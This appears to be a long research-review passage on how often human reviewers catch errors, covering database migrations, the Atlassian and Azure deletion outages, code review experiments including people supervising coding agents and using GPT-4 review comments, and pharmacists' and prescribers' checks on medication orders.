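- **Rare rows.** Some migrations work through a large table in batches over a long period. GitLab tests a sample of these batches for 30 minutes in total. If one batch out of 10,000 contains a row that causes an error, and the job gets through 200 batches, it has a 2% chance of finding it.
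- **Purpose.** A migration that drops the wrong table can run quickly and without errors.

A realistic copy also contains customers' private data, so only GitLab's database maintainers can read the full logs. Other reviewers see the summary. GitLab considered anonymizing the copy but decided against it, partly because a missed field could leak data and partly because altering the data would change how long queries take.

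### Experiments on operators' mistakes

There appears to be no controlled study of how many mistakes people catch when they read migrations. GitLab's documents describe failures that got past its reviewers, but don't include counts of those failures or of the mistakes reviewers caught. The closest evidence comes from two Rutgers University studies of the mistakes people make when operating a system and how many of these an automated test can detect.

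In the first study, Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to look after a working copy of an online auction site (*Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, 2004). Fourteen were graduate students, and the rest were technical staff or professional programmers. Some tasks were planned maintenance, such as adding a server or moving the database to a faster machine. In others, the researchers broke something and the volunteer had to find and fix it. The volunteers worked directly on the running system, and nobody reviewed their changes beforehand.

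The participants made 42 mistakes in 43 sessions. Twenty-four were configuration errors and 14 were incorrect software restarts. Eight people attempted the database move, which took an average of two hours and 20 minutes. Two of them, including an expert, forgot to give the application permission to use the new database, and the whole site stopped working. Another left the database's administrator account without a password. A fourth installed the database on the slower of two disks and never noticed.

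The researchers then built a system to test a changed component before it went live. It isolates the component, sends it copies of real requests, and compares its replies with those from a component known to work. They estimated that this would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes (two-thirds), and that testing on a separate copy of the site would have caught 17 (40%). The second estimate rested on their own judgement about which mistakes such a test would reveal.

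The system did much worse on silent defects, the mistakes with no immediate effect. The researchers could recreate 40 of the mistakes, and the system caught 22 of the 29 that had an immediate effect but only four of the 11 that didn't. In those four cases, volunteers had set up a new server without correctly configuring the existing ones to use it. The site kept working as before, so the mistake showed up only when the researchers tested the old and new servers together. In a further trial, seven students used the system themselves. It caught six of their nine mistakes, and two of the three it missed had no immediate effect.

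GitLab's clone is more like the separate copy than it is like the Rutgers system, because it gets no live requests. But people who test a change on a separate copy can make new mistakes when they repeat it on the real site. A migration avoids some of these mistakes by running the same script in both places. So neither percentage is a good estimate of what a rehearsal like GitLab's would catch.

The second study, *Understanding and Validating Database System Administration*, by Oliveira, Nagaraja and colleagues, surveyed 51 experienced database administrators in 2006. Of these, 84% tested their changes in an environment that differed from the live one, and the test machines typically held only a fraction of the data. Respondents who mentioned problems with deploying changes estimated that these problems occurred about once a month.

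The researchers wrote scripts that imitated an administrator at work, each containing a mistake based on the survey. Their testing system caught 19 of the 23 mistakes, including a missing index. When the researchers replayed 10,000 requests without the index, 13 requests took an average of 32 minutes longer. A reviewer could easily overlook the missing index in the SQL, but would notice delays that long.

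Comparing replies doesn't work for a change in structure, because a database with a new structure may correctly give different replies. The researchers therefore had the administrator first declare the intended change in a simple form, such as adding a column to a particular table. After the administrator made the change, the system compared the old and new structures with the declaration. This comparison caught a script that dropped the wrong table and another that removed the wrong column. The declaration has to be correct, and the comparison misses any mistake that the administrator makes in both the declaration and the change itself.

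Three of the four mistakes the system missed caused no errors or obvious slowdown during the test. A user had too many privileges, someone had deleted log files, and a memory setting was so low that a few requests took slightly longer. The fourth was a column too small for its data, which the system missed because the declaration didn't cover column sizes. The researchers both chose the mistakes and built the system that looked for them, so it may catch a smaller share in practice than the 19 out of 23 it caught here. That result also doesn't measure how well human reviewers would do.

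### Atlassian's deletion of 883 sites

On 5 April 2022, the software company Atlassian deleted the sites of 775 customers by mistake. The deletion didn't alter the structure of a database, but it posed a similar problem for reviewers to a migration, since the script was sound and the error was in the data it used. Atlassian wanted to remove an old app, Insight, from the sites that had it installed (Atlassian, 2022). One team requested the deletion and another ran it. The first team was supposed to supply the app's ID for each site, but supplied the IDs of the sites themselves.

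The deletion service accepted identifiers for both apps and sites, and it deleted whichever one it was given without warning which it was about to delete. The script's peer reviewers concentrated on which service it called and how. Both were correct, but nobody checked what the identifiers referred to.

Two tests also failed to reveal the mistake. Atlassian ran the script in its staging environment, but the identifiers didn't exist there, so the test couldn't show what the script would delete. It then ran the script on 30 real sites and removed only the app, as intended, because someone had collected the correct identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding between the teams. The next run used the same script with the wrong list, so the success on the 30 sites was no evidence that it was safe.

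The error was inferable at best. Atlassian doesn't say whether the two kinds of identifier look different. If they don't, a reviewer would have had to look one up to find the problem. Showing "entire site" beside each identifier in the preview would have made it a stated error.

The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01. Atlassian's monitoring didn't raise an alarm, because the sites had gone through the normal deletion process. The first customer complained at 07:46. By then the script had probably deleted about 300 sites, assuming a steady pace. Staff didn't connect the complaint with the script until 08:53. No customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days for their sites, because Atlassian had no automated way to restore so many at once.

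Atlassian's first remedy was to require "soft deletes", which make data unavailable but keep it for a time so staff can restore it. Customers would still have lost access that morning, but the company could probably have restored it much sooner. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete data and planned to add a delay before deleting a site.

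## Reviewing a code diff

Nobody appears to have measured how many mistakes people catch in infrastructure plans or database migrations, but researchers have measured this for code. In a code review, a developer other than the author reads a proposed change and either accepts it or asks for corrections. The reviewer usually sees a diff, divided by file, and comments beside the relevant lines. Many studies count these comments because they are easy to collect, but comments show only what reviewers noticed. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers seed the code with known errors so they can also count what reviewers missed.

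### What reviewers comment on

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the findings of nine reviews at an engineering software company and 23 reviews by groups of students. The company's reviewers reported 388 defects and the students reported 371. About 75% of these were maintainability defects, which don't affect the software's visible behavior but make the code harder to understand or change, such as a misleading name or duplicated code. The rest were mostly functional defects, which make the software behave wrongly. Excluding false alarms, maintainability defects made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'.

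Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, found a similar split by a different method. They compared the code developers submitted with the code reviewers finally accepted, and classified more than 1,400 changes made in between. Depending on the sample, 69% to 81% of the changes concerned maintainability. Of the more than 30 open-source projects they examined that claimed to review their code, only two reviewed every change. In those two, developers made 10% to 22% of the changes without a written request from a reviewer, so counting comments misses some of what review achieves.

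*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, by Bacchelli and Bird, reports that finding defects was the main reason people at Microsoft gave for reviewing code. But only a small proportion of the 570 review comments it classified concerned defects, and most of those were about minor errors of logic. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a later Microsoft paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern maintainability. The title overstates this result, because 15% of comments can still be a lot of bugs if reviewers write enough of them.

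None of these percentages is a catch rate. Suppose reviewers of a billing system report 60 maintainability defects and 20 functional ones, which gives the usual 75:25 split. If the code contained 20 functional defects, the reviewers caught all of them. If it contained 200, they caught 10%. The split is the same in both cases. In general, if the code contains F functional defects and M maintainability defects, and reviewers catch them at rates c(F) and c(M), then

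functional share of findings = F × c(F) / (F × c(F) + M × c(M))

The studies measure the left side but none of the four quantities on the right. The share also depends on what happened before the review. The programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had already tested their code, which removes some functional defects but not misleading names.

Automated tools could have made some of the comments that reviewers write. *Concerns identified in code review* (Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe) examined 417 concerns that reviewers had raised in seven Java projects. Five popular tools that check code without running it could have accurately detected 22% of them, and simple new rules could have detected another 16%. *Can static analysis tools find more defects?* (Mehrpour and LaToza, 2023) estimated that tools could detect up to 76% of 1,323 defects, but that upper limit includes tools nobody has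 built yet.

### How many seeded errors reviewers find

*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) examined whether reviewers do better if they read a change's tests before the code being tested. Tests are short programs that check whether other code gives the right results, and a diff often contains both the tests and the code they check. The researchers took two changes from an open-source Java project and made sure that the first contained four bugs and two maintainability issues, and the second five bugs and three maintainability issues. They asked 92 developers to look for both kinds of problem and randomly assigned each review to one of three arrangements.

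| What the reviewer saw | Bugs found in main code | Maintainability issues found in main code | Bugs found in tests | Maintainability issues found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% |
| Main code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Main code only | 28% | 18% | Not shown | Not shown |

Reviewers missed at least two-thirds of the bugs in the main code under every arrangement, although they knew they were looking for errors and each change had at least six. The small differences between arrangements in how many of these bugs they found could easily be due to chance. Only two differences between the orders were statistically significant. People who started with the tests found more of the bugs in the tests, but fewer of the maintainability issues in the main code. They took about the same time overall, so starting with the tests seems to have shifted their attention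 from the main code to the tests without increasing it.

Reviews were short, with averages between five and a half and just over seven minutes. The developers had never worked on the project, so someone reviewing their own team's code might do better. But errors were much more common than in real changes, which probably raised the catch rate, as in the permission-prompt experiments.

Cosmetic problems can also make functional defects harder to find. In *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, Albayrak and Davenport gave 88 first-year computing students about 100 lines of Java with six functional defects. Some students got a clean version, and others got one with bad names, bad indentation or both. The clean group found an average of 2.22 functional defects (37%). Bad names alone made no clear difference (2.32), but the average was only 1.79 with bad indentation and 1.63 (27%)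 with both.

The students also reported many functional defects and other problems that didn't exist. Even with the clean version, they made an average of 5.61 false reports, about two and a half for each functional defect they found. The average rose to 6.96 when the code had both cosmetic problems. But students whose code had only one of the problems made fewer false reports than those with the clean version, which is hard to explain if untidy code simply confuses people. Perhaps students given clean code and a checklist of naming and indentation faults began to see faults in good lines. The students had no experience of code review and were not assigned entirely at random, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. Automatic formatting takes so little effort that a team needn't wait for better evidence before using it.

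### Telling reviewers what to look for

A team can also try to improve reviews by giving reviewers instructions. *Less is More* (2022) found that asking developers to focus on security helped them detect vulnerabilities. Adding a security checklist brought no further improvement, even when the list was tailored to the change under review.

Some earlier experiments found that reviewers with a checklist did better than those without guidance. Both results make sense if much of a checklist's benefit comes from reminding people what kind of problem to look for, which a single sentence can do as well. A checklist also only helps if reviewers use it. The company that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed had one with 90 items, but its reviewers hardly used it and some employees didn't know it existed.

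The instruction to focus on security may make reviewers miss other problems, which wouldn't show up in a count of vulnerabilities. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, reviewers who paid more attention to the tests found less in the main code. A reviewer who is thinking about attackers could similarly overlook a wrong discount.

### File order and the size of a change

Most review tools list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested how this affects whether reviewers catch errors at the bottom of the list. The researchers asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change with five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. The participants did not know in advance that there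 were bugs.

One bug was in a function that calculates discounts. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the condition below it was `membershipLevel > 2`, so customers at level 2 got no discount. This was a stated error, because the reviewer could see both the rule and the code that broke it. When the file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last.

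The other bug was a missing `break` in a list of shipping rates. After the program applied the UK rate, it continued into the next case and doubled the price. The position of this file made less difference: 26 of 50 people (52%) found the bug when the file came first and 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a gap that could be due to chance. A missing `break` is a well-known mistake in Java, and people may recognize it on sight even when they are tired, whereas to find the discount bug they had to read a sentence and compare it with a condition.

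Fregnan and colleagues report the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the bug when its file came last. Odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so they fell from 34/22 to 18/32. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) misstates this as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected, and leaves out the bug that showed no clear effect.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them said afterwards that the position of the bugs had not affected whether they found them. Reviewers on real projects seem to behave similarly. In 138 Java projects on GitHub, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines and for test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet.

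At Microsoft, according to Czerwonka and colleagues, the share of comments that code authors find useful starts to fall noticeably once a review has 20 or more files. The reviewer's familiarity with the code also matters. Code authors considered only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time. These figures show only indirectly how many errors reviewers catch, because a comment can be useful without preventing a bug. They do suggest that a newcomer's review of a long diff is a poor safeguard.

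An outage at Microsoft in May 2023 shows how a large diff can hide a destructive line. Azure DevOps, a service for storing code and managing software projects, went down in the South Brazil region for more than ten hours. According to Microsoft, engineers had replaced an outdated library and rewritten the calls to it throughout the code, which produced a large, mostly mechanical diff. One of those calls was in a job that deletes old copies of databases, and the rewritten call deleted the server that held the database instead of just the database.

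The change first went to Microsoft's internal systems, where the job found no old copies to delete. In South Brazil it found one, and deleted a server with 17 production databases. The earlier deployment, like Atlassian's successful run on 30 sites, seemed reassuring only because it had never triggered the mistake.

The change was meant to keep the same behaviour with a new library. Anyone who compared the old call with the new one could have seen that it now deleted a different kind of object, but the reviewer had to notice this among a long series of similar, harmless replacements. The usual advice to separate mechanical edits from changes in behaviour wouldn't have helped much, because everyone believed this was a mechanical edit. A list of every call that deletes something would have been much shorter than the full diff.

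Reviewers now seem to be writing fewer comments per line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects used in AI research and development. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI help, and to 46% for other changes. Meanwhile, the share of changes without signs of AI help that got a formal review stayed at about 80%. The paper interprets this as a sign of reduced attention, which is plausible. But comments per line would also fall if AI tools removed the small faults that people used to point out, or made changes longer by adding routine code.

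### Silent defects in an agent's code

In most of these experiments, participants read a finished change that someone else had written. People who work with a coding agent also decide how to test its work, often while looking at a list of passed checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these people catch silent defects in this situation.

Each of the 36 participants supervised an agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automated checks fail in another two, and had a silent defect in the remaining two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

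They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
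| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different set of defects. The average is less informative than the reasons participants missed defects, which the researchers traced through logs of each participant's actions.

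In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than accept the passed checks. In 23 cases, what they did was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases, the participant tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognized what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without such a test.

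In the billing task, general checks missed the defect. The supplied example gave the right answer, and so did a test with a cancelled charge. To find the defect, participants had to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and notice that the total wasn't zero, or spot the mistake in the code. Most of those who failed never saw any evidence of the defect. Five people produced evidence but misread it, like the radiologists who looked straight at a nodule and decided it was harmless.

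In four of the 43 failures, the participant recognized the defect but couldn't repair it. These would have counted as successes in an ordinary preview, where the reviewer only has to reject the change. Counting them as catches, the catch rate was about 45% (32 of 71), assuming that the two people who fixed a defect without a specific test also knew what they were fixing.

Participants were usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect (4.30) than when they didn't (4.12). A team would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

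Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was a little more informative. Sixteen participants fixed only one of their two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they fixed. However, people use such scales differently, so a 4 from one participant didn't mean more checking than a 3 from another. The question is most useful for comparing a person's reviews with their own earlier ones.

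Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating work to an agent may not teach people to spot defects in the result.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went to correcting the code and testing it again, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A system that measured diligence by clicks and keystrokes could therefore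 rank reviewers in the wrong order.

Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, said this suggested there was "a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Reviewers at work seldom get this kind of feedback, because a silent defect may not be discovered for months, if ever.

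A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and if two or three of them had done better, most of the difference would have disappeared. A larger experiment could test whether vigilance wears off this quickly.

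*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code that was either labelled as AI-generated or unlabelled. The label led people to spend longer on the code but did not make them examine it more thoroughly.

### AI-written review comments

Many teams now have an AI model review a change before or alongside a person. The model may find errors that the person would have missed, but the person may also look only where the model found problems. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) tested both possibilities with 29 developers, nearly all of them professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in small Java and Python programs. They compared 72 reviews, divided equally among three conditions. Developers started from nothing in the first, from a review written by GPT-4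 in the second, and from a review that pointed out every planted issue in the third. The researchers wrote the reviews for the third condition but told participants they were automatic.

GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average. The developers who started from these reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as those who had no help. They found hardly any planted issues that GPT-4 hadn't already mentioned. If they had searched as well as the unaided developers and added what they found to GPT-4's list, they should have done better than both GPT-4 and the unaided developers.

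The locations of their comments point to the same explanation. Developers commented on 484 different lines across the unaided reviews and 371 with GPT-4's help, and those who received the same GPT-4 review tended to comment near the lines it had flagged. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Their final reviews contained an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 in the unaided reviews, but the additional issues were mostly minor. One serious bug GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

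The developers with the complete review usually reported all the planted issues, because they kept the comments they were given. They didn't save any time, since they still had to check each comment against the code. They were also no more confident than the other developers. Because the review included every planted issue, this condition can't show whether they would have noticed one missing from a nearly perfect review.

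Comments don't always narrow a reviewer's search. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, also led by Spadini, in which reviewers saw an existing comment about one bug. The comment didn't make them overlook other kinds of bugs, and it reminded them of a kind they didn't usually check for. Reviewers may treat a single comment as a hint but a complete review as a finished job. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it directly. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own.

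GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably find many more of the planted issues. That would raise the number of errors the person and model catch together, but it wouldn't by itself make the person look for the issues the model missed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) also used an old model, ChatGPT-4, to review 240 changes that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10% of the issues the people had raised, though about 40% of its additional comments pointed to real problems. The people and the model found different things, which is a reason to use both as long as each still does its own search.

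More AI output also gives reviewers more to read. In late 2024, Meta ran a randomized trial of a tool that writes corrections in response to reviewers' comments. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when reviewers could see the corrections, because they felt responsible for checking them too. Meta withdrew the tool, then brought it back with the corrections shown to the author but collapsed for the reviewer, and the delay disappeared. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a similar result from an industry study of 4,335 changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments, but changes took longer to close on average.

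There appears to be no newer experiment that measures how many seeded errors people find with and without comments from a current model. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still relied on the study of 29 developers when it warned against trusting AI reviews too much. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Tufano and colleagues' results make the AI-alone condition the most interesting, because without it a team can't tell whether its human reviewers add anything to the issues the AI lists.

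## Checking a medication order

Software often checks a medication order before a colleague does, as with AI comments on code. A hospital order then goes through several more checks before the patient gets the drug. Each check relies on different information, so an error that is obvious at one check may be impossible to see at another.

### The path of an order

In a hospital with electronic prescribing, the prescriber (usually a doctor) opens the patient's record and enters the order. Software compares the order with the record and may show an alert, for example if the patient is allergic to the drug. The prescriber can change the order or override the alert. A pharmacist then reviews the order, and staff dispense the drug from the pharmacy or an automated cabinet. Finally, a nurse confirms who the patient is and gives the drug.

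According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, inspectors of US hospitals expect a pharmacist to review almost every order before anyone dispenses the drug. One exception is an emergency in which waiting could harm the patient.

| Checker | What they check | What they compare it with | An error that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | The order on the screen | What they meant to order | A mistaken belief about the right dose |
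| Alert software | The order | Recorded allergies, test results and other drugs | An allergy that nobody recorded |
| Pharmacist reviewing the order | The order | The patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs, and standard doses | A reasonable order meant for someone else |
| Pharmacist checking the filled drug | The drug itself | The order | A mistake in the order |
| Nurse at the bedside | The drug and the patient's wristband | The order | A reasonable order meant for someone else |

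The prescriber, the software and the reviewing pharmacist check whether the order is right. Later checks mainly cover whether staff are carrying it out correctly. A nurse may still notice a bad order, especially if the patient says they have never taken the drug before, but the routine bedside check relies on the order being correct.

Many hospitals print a barcode on the patient's wristband for the nurse to scan. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of blood samples that staff had taken from one patient and labelled as another's. These errors were less than a third as common in facilities with electronic identification as in those that checked by hand. Staff can get around this check by keeping a copy of the wristband and scanning it away from the bedside. Even a proper scan confirms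 only that this is the patient named in the order, so it will still succeed if the doctor ordered the drug for the wrong patient.

### Why prescribers override alerts

Prescribers override most of the alerts they see. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and found that they overrode 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). The prescribers may not have been paying attention, or most of the alerts may have been unhelpful. To find out which, someone has to check the patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate.

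Two studies did this for outpatients. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined alerts about drugs that interact with each other, in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function. The last row of the table combines the other percentages to estimate what share of alerts ended in an inappropriate override.

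| | Drug interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts over three years | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Share overridden | 60% | 78% |
| Overrides examined | 496 | 289 |
| Share of these judged appropriate | 68% | 29% |
| Estimated share of all alerts overridden inappropriately | 19% | 55% |

The override rates are fairly close, but the kidney alerts led to almost three times as many inappropriate overrides per alert. Like an approval rate, an override rate doesn't show how many of the decisions were wrong. The estimates are rough, partly because the interaction study sampled from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, and they may have made better or worse decisions than their colleagues. An audit of overrides also leaves out cases where a prescriber obeyed an alert that was wrong.

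In most of the appropriate kidney overrides, the patient's kidney function had temporarily dipped below the drug's limit. The software compared one test result with a threshold, while the doctor could also consider earlier results. In the same study, 40 prescribers received almost half of the kidney alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among prescribers who received 20 or fewer. Habituation could explain the difference, but prescribers who get many such alerts may also have more patients whose kidney problems they already know about.

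Hospitals can try to limit alerts to cases where experts agree on what the prescriber should do. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of such alerts for a group of blood thinners. Prescribers changed the order in about a third of cases (83 of 243). The paper calls this a high response rate, although prescribers accepted 40% of the interaction alerts in the Harvard practices, which had also screened out unimportant warnings. At first, the record system didn't keep the original order when a prescriber corrected it because of an alert, so the researchers had to change how the system stored orders before they could see what the alert had prevented.

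### When an alert is missing or wrong

Prescribers may also stop looking for errors themselves because they expect the software to warn them. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to enter orders for nine invented patients, each with a short history and a list of three or eight drugs. One drug on every list was a clear error, serious enough that the student should not have prescribed it.

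For three of the patients, the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly flagged the error. For the remaining three, it missed the error and gave a false alert about a safe drug on the same list. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a drug reference built into the system.

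| Alerts | Real errors missed | Safe drug wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Real error not flagged, safe drug flagged | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, the students caught about half of the errors. Correct alerts raised the catch rate to 92%, and faulty ones lowered it to 22%, even though students could consult the drug reference throughout. Lyell and colleagues report that faulty alerts led to 28.7% more missed errors, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase was 58%.

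The effect of faulty alerts seemed to depend on the type of error. Students missed 28 harmful drug interactions without alerts and 60 with faulty alerts, while missed wrong drugs rose from 57 to 116. Missed dose errors rose only from 55 to 72, perhaps because students were already missing most of them without alerts. The paper doesn't report how many chances students had to catch each type of error, so catch rates can't be calculated from these counts.

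The results can be used to estimate how reliable alerts must be to do more good than harm. Suppose the software gives a correct alert for a share p of errors, and fails as it did in the experiment for the rest. Then

catch rate = 0.917p + 0.222(1 − p)

If the system correctly flags about 41% of errors, the overall catch rate equals the 50.9% that students caught without alerts. The share of unflagged errors that prescribers catch would probably depend on how many errors the system flags, because earlier research cited by Lyell and colleagues found that people rely more heavily on automation that is usually right. But even if prescribers caught no unflagged errors, correct alerts for 56% of errors would be enough to match the students who had no alerts. A system can therefore improve the overall catch rate while making people much worse at catching the errors it misses.

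Every missing alert came with a false one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the missing alert alone. A student who dealt with the false alert may have felt that they had found the problem with that list, much as the developers who received GPT-4's review rarely found issues that weren't in it. A test with missing alerts and no false ones would isolate the effect of the missing alerts. The students were also inexperienced, and their mistakes had no consequences. On the other hand, errors were unusually common, as in the permission-prompt experiments. Every list contained one, and half of the lists with alerts had faulty alerts.

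Neither an interruption nor a longer list clearly changed how many errors the students missed. With faulty alerts, they missed 79% of errors when the list had three drugs and 75% when it had eight. Their explanations for overriding correct alerts also suggest a problem other than inattention. Some wrote that the dose was the patient's usual one, or named the condition the drug was meant to treat, as if a reason to prescribe the drug were a reason to ignore the danger.

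### What pharmacists catch

A pharmacist can find many errors without knowing what the prescriber intended. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* reports that pharmacists in children's clinics in Saudi Arabia found most errors by looking up the drug in a standard reference or recalculating the dose from the child's weight. One inferable error was an 8 mL dose of a medicine, which a pharmacist recognized as too little because the dose in the standard reference was 7.5 mg per kilogram every eight hours.

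Field studies of pharmacists resemble the studies that count comments on code. *Description of pharmacists' reported interventions to prevent prescribing errors* classified 2,564 interventions at a hospital in the Riyadh region and found that 54% concerned a wrong dose. *Improving feedback on junior doctors' prescribing errors* reports 781 errors that researchers identified at two English hospital sites, of which only 22% were wrong doses. Another 22% were failures to order a drug the patient needed, usually one they had been taking before they came to hospital.

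Omissions ought to be harder for pharmacists to catch than wrong doses, although the hospitals and the categories differ too much for a comparison to show this. A pharmacist who reviews orders one at a time has no order to review for a missing drug. They have to compare the full list with what the patient takes at home, and there may be no record of that.

The errors pharmacists find may be only a small part of the total. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* (Wilkes, Kalfsvel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch hospital where 1,914 of 145,574 prescriptions were held for a pharmacist and 448 of those, or 0.3% of all prescriptions, contained errors. About 15% of orders at the English sites contained an error, and *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* found errors in 7.5% of 44,726 prescribed items. At a rate of 7.5%, the Dutch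 prescriptions would have contained about 10,900 errors, and pharmacists would have found only 4% of them. The true share is probably higher, because studies differ in what they count as an error and the Dutch prescribers may have made fewer errors. But the gap is large enough that finding 448 errors is not evidence that the system is safe.

Once a pharmacist has found an error, stopping it seems much easier. Of the Dutch errors with a known outcome, 94% were resolved.

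A comparison at a Chinese centre that prepares drugs for infusion gives a better idea of how much pharmacists can miss. Pharmacists there rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved, using two ways of working. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports what they found in two groups of almost 40,000 prescriptions each.

| Problem found | Control group | "Pharmacist-oriented" group |
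|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 8 | 44 |
| Wrong dose | 15 | 46 |
| Wrong route | 7 | 49 |
| Wrong frequency | 2 | 45 |
| Wrong liquid for diluting the drug, or wrong amount of it | 29 | 117 |
| Combination of drugs without evidence | 23 | 51 |
| Drug used for an unapproved purpose | 10 | 48 |
| Total | 94 | 400 |

If both groups of prescriptions contained about the same number of errors, and the pharmacists applied the same standard to both, those in the control group caught less than a quarter of the errors (94 out of at least 400). They would have caught almost none of the wrong frequencies, but nearly half of the unsupported combinations. If the new way of working led pharmacists to object to prescriptions they would previously have accepted, some of the extra 306 findings are not errors the control group missed. The software had approved all 494 prescriptions that pharmacists objected to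 across the two groups.

None of these field studies used seeded errors, though some pharmacists take tests with known ones. According to *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, pharmacists at a Chinese women and children's hospital rotate every hour to avoid fatigue and must score at least 90 on an error-detection test before they can review prescriptions. The test shows that they can recognize errors when they know they are being examined, but not how many they notice during an ordinary shift.

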